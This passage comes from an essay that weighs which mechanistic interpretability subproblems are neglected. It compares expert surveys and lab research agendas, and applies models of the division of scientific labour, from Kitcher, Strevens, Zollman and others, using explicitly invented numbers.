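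The replies were mixed. One reader welcomed the critique and suggested another case, saying that safety researchers had developed causal scrubbing, which tests explanations by swapping activations, without much reference to the closely related work of Geiger, Icard and Potts on causal abstraction. Another thought some claims were too strong and pointed out that toy problems have often led to theories that helped with real ones. A third downvoted the post because reinventing an idea can be valuable in itself, but agreed that the field had weak incentives to produce results.

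Causal abstraction remains a small research area by any count. Sharkey and colleagues value it as a formal foundation but note that it hasn't yet shown which parts of a network an explanation should describe. It is not a separate topic in the expert survey or a research area on DeepMind's list. Its supporters could fairly reply that many people now use its experiments under other names, such as activation patching.

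Studying training dynamics might help researchers predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability. Nanda devoted an instalment to the subject in 2022, and Sharkey and colleagues hope to connect the formation of small mechanisms with changes in the whole model. The experts ranked it 50th, rating its importance 3.75 and its tractability 3.29. It isn't among DeepMind's research areas, although the team wants to use a model's internals to influence training.

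According to Sharkey and colleagues, nobody has a satisfactory formal definition of a feature, and it is unclear whether networks really use superposition or whether it is only a useful way to describe them. They also say that researchers have studied how a network might store features in superposition much more than how it might compute with them. As an example of the practical consequences, they cite an OpenAI experiment that ran GPT-4 on the output of an SAE with 16 million features instead of its own activations. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Better theory might explain what the SAE missed, though it might be unnecessary if SAEs improve. The experts also disagreed sharply about these foundational questions.

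Fewer sources argue for more work on attention. Sharkey and colleagues explain that single attention heads, like neurons, often do several unrelated things, and that a model may spread one representation across several heads. Sparse dictionaries have no obvious way to handle that. Barez and colleagues noted that SAE researchers have studied attention outputs least. Neither the experts nor DeepMind's team considered attention separately, so their lists don't show how much this matters.

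It is unclear how far results carry over to models other than language transformers. According to Sharkey and colleagues, the vast majority of mechanistic research has studied just three model families: an older design for recognising images, text models like BERT and text models like GPT. In the expert survey, all four topics on systems other than language models received too few ratings to be ranked. The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues shows that speech and multimodal studies have since grown, at least in work on sparse features.

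### The candidates compared

The table covers the subproblems that these sources name most often. Ranks in brackets are from the expert survey, and the last column is a judgement based on all the evidence above.

| Subproblem | Who names it | Reason | Work from 2025–26 | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning and agent behaviour | Google DeepMind; Sharkey and colleagues; O'Brien and colleagues (12th) | Most tools explain one token at a time | *Thought anchors*; *Thought branches*; Anthropic's investigations of incidents | Little-worked, widely called important |
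| Model diffing | Google DeepMind; Sharkey and colleagues; O'Brien and colleagues (28th) | Shows what training changed | Comparisons before and after reasoning training; nine works in Arb Research's 2025 review | Little-worked, widely called important |
| Standards for validating explanations | Sharkey and colleagues; O'Brien and colleagues (13th); the 2023 critique | Plausible explanations often fail tests | *AxBench*; *AuditBench*; tests with randomised models and SAEs | Called neglected, now busy |
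| Models other than language transformers | Sharkey and colleagues | Findings may not carry over | 11 SAE studies of speech and multimodal models in 2026 | Called neglected, now busy |
| Training dynamics | Nanda; Sharkey and colleagues; O'Brien and colleagues (50th) | Might predict new abilities | 14 works in Arb Research's 2025 review | Little-worked, no agreement |
| Causal abstraction | Sharkey and colleagues; a reply to the 2023 critique | Gives explanations a formal test | Three works in Arb Research's 2025 review | Little-worked, no agreement |
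| Attention mechanisms | Sharkey and colleagues; Barez and colleagues | Sparse dictionaries suit attention poorly | Few studies of SAEs on attention outputs | Little-worked, no agreement |
| Conceptual foundations | Sharkey and colleagues; O'Brien and colleagues (55th) | No agreed definition of a feature | Goodfire's work on neurons and parameter decomposition | Little-worked, no agreement |

Model diffing is the clearest case in the first group. Arb Research's headcount for it is among the lowest in interpretability, and the sources that discuss it describe it as useful. Long reasoning is a less certain member of the group because, although it is clearly important, its headcount is unknown. If Anthropic's investigations involve dozens of people, long reasoning may already have moved into the second group.

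The two subproblems in the second group count as busy only by a low standard. Most of the new work on other models is about speech and images, and much less is about state space models and other alternatives to the transformer. For validation, a good test for circuits would probably add more than another benchmark for SAEs.

Funders face the hardest choices in the last group. Its four subproblems could all be neglected, or few people could be working on them because researchers reasonably think the work is unlikely to produce results soon. The survey's wording is unfavorable to these subproblems, since $10 million over two years is a poor test of research that might need ten years. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions put long-term work at a disadvantage.

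### Authors who recommend their own field

These sources are not fully independent. Nanda wrote the 2022 list, co-wrote the 2025 review and leads the DeepMind team, and another of the review's 29 authors wrote the 2023 critique. When the same problem appears in three of these documents, the agreement may reflect one person's opinion.

Many of the authors work on what they recommend. Sharkey and colleagues suggest a developmental view of how mechanisms form and cite work by a co-author, Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus. Atticus Geiger, known for causal abstraction, is also a co-author. DeepMind's team discloses that it supervised the papers on reasoning models that it praises. The critic who urged safety researchers to read more widely kept referring them to a survey the critic had co-written.

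O'Brien and colleagues' sample has a similar problem. They mainly invited researchers who had first-authored papers they had chosen as examples of each topic, then asked respondents to rate the fields they knew best. Because the answers were anonymous, they can't tell which respondents were rating their own work. They suggest recording each respondent's expertise next time.

This pattern can arise without self-interest, because people who become convinced that a problem is neglected have a good reason to work on it and will then recommend it sincerely. Specialists also know which experiments are feasible, which outsiders often misjudge. They know less about how much the same money would achieve elsewhere, and a claim of neglect depends on that comparison.

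Recommendations that go against an author's interest therefore deserve extra weight. Nanda withdrew his list. DeepMind's team says that interpretability has only a limited advantage in AI control, the effort to get safe work out of models that may be untrustworthy. The team also says that anyone using a model's internals to improve training must first beat the simple alternative of better data. The 2025 review spends pages on the faults of SAEs, although several of its authors had helped to develop them. The low score for features and circuits also carries more weight because it came from people who had named interpretability as a field they knew.

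An author can add another problem to a list without giving anything up, and none of the lists identifies which projects should lose researchers so that the neglected ones can gain them. The expert survey comes closest, because some subjects have to rank near the bottom, but its respondents disagreed about circuits, the subject with the most researchers to spare.

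## Theories of how researchers spread across problems

Since the 1980s, economists and philosophers of science have used simple mathematical models to study how a fixed number of researchers ought to divide themselves between approaches, and why they might not. None of these models is about interpretability. They offer possible explanations for why some of its subproblems are crowded and others neglected, but confirming one would require data on what interpretability researchers knew and wanted.

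### Kitcher's case for hedging

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher imagines chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray images, or they can guess and build toy models. Everyone agrees that any one chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so they all choose that method. But only the toy models would have worked, so the chemists never find the structure.

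Each chemist chose sensibly, but no one was pursuing an alternative in case they were wrong. Kitcher's historical example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move a continent, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory. Kitcher thinks science was better off for their stubbornness, even if the evidence at the time was against them.

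To work out how large the hedge should be, Kitcher gives each method a return function, which is the chance that it succeeds with $n$ people working on it. One simple version is

$$p(n) = p\,(1 - e^{-kn})$$

where $p$ is the ceiling that the chance approaches as more people join, and $k$ measures how quickly the method responds to effort. Early recruits add a lot and later ones very little. It pays to divide the community when it is large, when the methods respond quickly, or when their ceilings are fairly close.

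Kitcher then shows that ambition can produce a division of labor that pure truth-seeking doesn't. Suppose the chemists want a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. Each chemist's chance of winning is then $p(n)/n$, which falls as more chemists join the popular method. Eventually a selfish chemist has a better chance with the less promising method, because it has fewer rivals.

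### A hundred researchers and two methods

The numbers in this example are invented. A hundred researchers choose between methods A and B, whose chances of success with $n$ people are

$$p_A(n) = 0.6\,(1 - e^{-n/20}) \qquad p_B(n) = 0.3\,(1 - e^{-n/20})$$

Success by either method solves the problem. If everyone chooses A, the chance is $0.6(1 - e^{-5})$, or 59.6 percent. If $n$ people choose A and the methods succeed or fail independently, it is

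$$P(n) = 1 - [1 - p_A(n)]\,[1 - p_B(100 - n)]$$

Now suppose that each method earns the same prize if it works, shared equally among the people using it. With 72 people on A and 28 on B, someone on A expects 0.584/72, or 0.00811 of a prize, and someone on B expects 0.226/28, or 0.00807. Switching would lower that to 0.00792 for someone on A and 0.00801 for someone on B, so nobody moves. The chance that at least one method works is 67.8 percent. Kitcher's approximation, which divides people in proportion to the ceilings, would put only 67 on A. It assumes that the smaller group is big enough to bring its method close to its ceiling, which isn't quite true here.

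The best split is the one at which an extra person would add the same amount to $P$ on either side:

$$p_A'(n)\,[1 - p_B(100-n)] = p_B'(100-n)\,[1 - p_A(n)]$$

For these functions the condition reduces to

$$n = 50 + 10 \ln \frac{0.6 \times 0.7}{0.3 \times 0.4} \approx 62.5$$

With about 62 people on A and 38 on B, the chance is 68.2 percent. Credit-seeking therefore recovers nearly all of what the community loses when everyone picks the better method. Hedging also requires enough researchers. With the same two methods and only 25 researchers, all of them should work on A.

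So far the failure of one method has told us nothing about the other. But two methods can depend on the same assumption. SAEs and transcoders, for example, both rely on the idea that a network's activity breaks down into a few active features at a time. If $s$ is the chance that the shared assumption is true, and each method's overall prospects stay as they were, then

$$P = s\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{p_A}{s}\right)\left(1 - \frac{p_B}{s}\right)\right]$$

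| How the methods are related | Best number on A | Chance at the best split | Chance with 72 on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most one can work | 57 | 83.0% | 81.0% |
| Independent | 62 or 63 | 68.2% | 67.8% |
| Shared assumption, 80% likely to be true | 66 | 64.6% | 64.5% |
| Shared assumption, 60% likely to be true | 100 | 59.6% | 59.0% |

Kitcher assumes for simplicity that at most one method can work. This is sometimes realistic. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (1987) observes that basic research occasionally has only one right approach, and nobody knows it in advance. In the bottom row, B can work only if A's approach is also sound, so people who move to B add almost no insurance and weaken A.

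The credit-seekers put 72 people on A in every row because a person's share depends on each method's own chances, not on how the two methods are related. They earn no extra credit for choosing a method that would fail for a different reason. A field could therefore look diverse because it uses many methods, even though most of its people rely on one idea.

### Credit for coming first

In science, most of the credit goes to whoever makes a discovery first, a convention called the priority rule. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), the philosopher Michael Strevens treats the rule as a way to divide researchers between programmes. He argues that it works especially well when a later success adds little to the first one, as is common.

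*Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (Muldoon and Weisberg, 2011) describes Marge, the scheme that Strevens compares with the priority rule. Under Marge, each researcher earns credit in proportion to how much they raise their own project's chance of success. The priority rule puts more researchers on the project with the higher potential than Marge does, and Strevens considers that closer to the best split.

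With the invented numbers, 57 people would work on A under Marge, and the chance of success would be 68.1 percent. Suppose instead that a crude version of the priority rule awards one prize to whichever method succeeds first, and that each is equally likely to be first if both work. Then 80 people would choose A, and the chance of success would fall to 66.7 percent. Other numbers might favour the priority rule, but this example shows that it can draw too many people to one method.

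Muldoon and Weisberg's main objection to Kitcher's and Strevens's models is that, in both, researchers know how many people work on each project and know each project's return function. Muldoon and Weisberg simulated 500 scientists choosing between two projects that differed only in how many people they needed. Scientists who could see everyone's choice divided themselves well, with most on the harder project. When each scientist could see only about 37 percent of the simulated community, a majority chose the easier project. Below about an eighth, nobody worked on the harder one. A scientist who can't see most of the people on the easy project overestimates how much one more person would add.

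Muldoon and Weisberg argue that scientists would struggle to extrapolate from the colleagues they can see to their whole field, because they mostly talk to people with similar interests and seldom know how large the field is. Interpretability fits this description well, since available counts of its researchers differ by more than a factor of three.

Return functions are even harder to know. Muldoon and Weisberg doubt that a project can have "a 60 percent chance" of success, because its approach either rests on sound assumptions or doesn't. They see the number as a bet that will differ between scientists. In their simulations of 500 scientists, letting beliefs about difficulty vary put between 1 and 7 percent on the wrong project, and nearly 12 percent when the projects differed more in difficulty. Most of these errors left too many scientists on the easier project, but with only 50 scientists,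 too many worked on the harder one.

Strevens later examined how the rule can go wrong. *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013) considers several possible causes of herding, in which one programme gets far more researchers than it should. Romero (2017) argues in *Novelty vs. Replicability* that if only the first finding earns credit, few people will check whether it holds up, and a division of labour that looks efficient may rest on results that don't replicate.

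Kleinberg and Oren show in *Mechanisms for (Mis)allocating Scientific Credit* that a community can also become more productive when some questions bring more credit than they deserve. In the invented example, if success with B earned about a third more credit than success with A, 63 people would choose A, which is the best split.

### Learning from one another's results

In the models so far, researchers choose once and their beliefs never change. Kevin Zollman's 2010 model adds learning. For example, clinicians might choose between two drugs, one that works 50 percent of the time and one that works 50.1 percent. Each clinician prescribes whichever drug currently seems better, then sees their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with.

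If every clinician sees every result, an unlucky run for the better drug can persuade them all to stop prescribing it, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. With fewer connections, some clinicians don't see the bad results and keep testing the drug. Zollman found that sparsely connected groups took longer to agree but more often agreed on the better drug. Stubborn clinicians had a similar effect, but stubbornness and sparse communication together could keep the group from agreeing at all. The ideal is therefore transient diversity, in which clinicians differ long enough to test the alternatives and then agree.

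*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) repeats the simulations with other parameter values. In groups of six, raising the better drug's success rate from 50.1 to 51 percent reduced the advantage of sparse networks to about two percentage points, and at 53 percent the advantage disappeared. The paper concludes that cutting communication is poor advice, since a real community can't tell whether it is in the narrow range where this helps. The benefit of transient diversity, however, appears across models.

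Zollman's historical example is also in doubt. The usual story is that in 1954 a gastroenterologist, Palmer, looked for bacteria in the stomachs of more than 1,000 people and found none. This discouraged researchers for about 30 years from pursuing the correct idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, analysed the English-language literature from the decade before Palmer's study and found that researchers had already largely abandoned the bacterial hypothesis. They suspect that clear historical cases of harm from too much communication are hard to find.

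The reaction against SAEs in 2025 looks a little like Zollman's unlucky run, because one laboratory's negative result persuaded many people. The resemblance is weak for detecting known concepts, since other groups had independently found similar problems. It is stronger for discovering unknown concepts, where there are few studies and more testing could easily change the conclusion.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Stanford's Christopher Potts argues informally for diversity in research topics. He worries about the harm of steering people away from a topic because he has seen language generation go from a niche topic to nearly the definition of AI, and reinforcement learning go from deeply unfashionable to very popular in 2022. He adds that someone who thinks analysis is overrated should still hope that others pursue it. However, his examples are all topics that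 later became popular, and a fair estimate of the harm would also need to include topics that deserved to be dropped.

### Crowding in interpretability

Ready-made tools are the best-documented influence on which problems researchers choose. Released sets of trained SAEs made some papers possible, and they may partly explain why sparse coding produces more papers per person than reverse engineering. It is unclear whether they drew people away from other subproblems, because they may have attracted people who would otherwise not have worked on interpretability, and companies may have released SAEs because people already wanted them. A better test would compare research on open models with and without released SAEs, before and after the release.

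If the tools did attract people, the theory has an odd consequence. Change the invented example so that each person on A gets as much done as two did before:

$$p_A(n) = 0.6\,(1 - e^{-n/10})$$

The best number of researchers on A falls from about 62 to 46 because A now needs fewer people, but the number of credit-seekers who choose it rises from 72 to 73. The chance of success still improves, to 68.9 percent, but the best split would give 70.8 percent. A good tool can therefore make a subproblem more overcrowded even if hardly anyone new joins it.

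Benchmarks probably also affect which problems researchers choose, but the evidence for this is weaker. Google DeepMind's work on SAE reconstruction scores shows that a measurable target can attract research effort. A benchmark also lets researchers publish checks of other people's work as new results, which might get around Romero's problem. That could explain why validation studies of SAEs multiplied while circuits received fewer, but it is equally possible that circuits are harder to test. Testing the publishing explanation would require comparing acceptance rates for papers with and without benchmark results, which nobody seems to have done.

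Mentors clearly influence what newcomers work on first, since training programmes such as MATS offer whatever projects their mentors propose, but how long that influence lasts is less clear. If former students keep using their mentor's methods for years, a popular mentor could keep a subproblem crowded after the reasons for working on it have gone. If there are many mentors who disagree, students who keep their mentors' methods would preserve the diversity that Zollman's model favours. Finding out how long the influence lasts would require tracking people's careers, which the headcounts don't do.

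Access to frontier models is different because it limits who can work on a problem at all. An outside academic can't repeat Anthropic's experiments on Claude's activations without the company's help. Suppose B in the original example required such access and only ten people had it. The best possible chance would then be 64.1 percent, and no amount of extra credit for B would raise it. The barrier is well documented, and it is reasonable to guess that many more researchers would work on these problems without it, though some academics might still prefer open models because others can repeat experiments on them.

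### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

People in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find out how to do the most good with limited resources, often compare problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. The test splits the value of one more person into three factors:

$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra person}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\%\text{ solved}} \times \frac{\%\text{ solved}}{\%\text{ more people}} \times \frac{\%\text{ more people}}{\text{extra person}}$$

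From left to right, the factors in this formula are importance, tractability and neglectedness. Neglectedness is 100 divided by the number of people already working on the problem, which is the percentage increase from adding one person. By Arb Research's midpoints, that increase is 5 percent for model diffing and 0.7 percent for reverse engineering. Model diffing is therefore about 7.5 times as neglected, or 3 to 20 times using the full ranges. The product of its importance and tractability would have to be lower by the same factor to cancel this advantage. The promise scores from O'Brien and colleagues' survey cover only importance and tractability.

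A problem with few researchers isn't necessarily neglected. In the invented example, the best split puts far fewer people on B than on A, yet adding a person to either problem would raise the chance of success by about 0.1 percentage points. B is neglected at the credit-seekers' split of 72 to 28, where another person would add 0.15 points on B and 0.06 on A.

The usual objection is that researchers are not interchangeable. Someone three times as productive with A as with B should choose A even at the credit-seekers' split, since three times 0.06 is more than 0.15. Retraining takes time, and people tend to do poor work on problems that bore them or on which they see no progress. DeepMind's team makes a similar adjustment when it asks what interpretability researchers can do better than others. The objection is weaker for newcomers, who have less to unlearn, and for people moving between similar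 methods, such as probes and steering.

The test also works badly when a problem needs a critical mass. For this case Kitcher uses a return function that rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each method needs 40 people to reach its ceiling:

$$p(n) = p\left[3\left(\frac{n}{40}\right)^2 - 2\left(\frac{n}{40}\right)^3\right] \quad \text{for } n < 40$$

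If all 100 people work on A, each expects 0.6 percent of a prize. Someone who moves to B alone expects less than 0.06 percent, so nobody moves. Kitcher's remedy is the laboratory director, who can move a whole group at once. The move is just worthwhile for a director with 14 people, but not for one with 13. After one group of 14 has moved, a second group of 14 would gain by following.

Interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have changed direction in much this way. A doctoral student who moves alone to a subproblem that only two other people work on may achieve very little, even if it looks very neglected.
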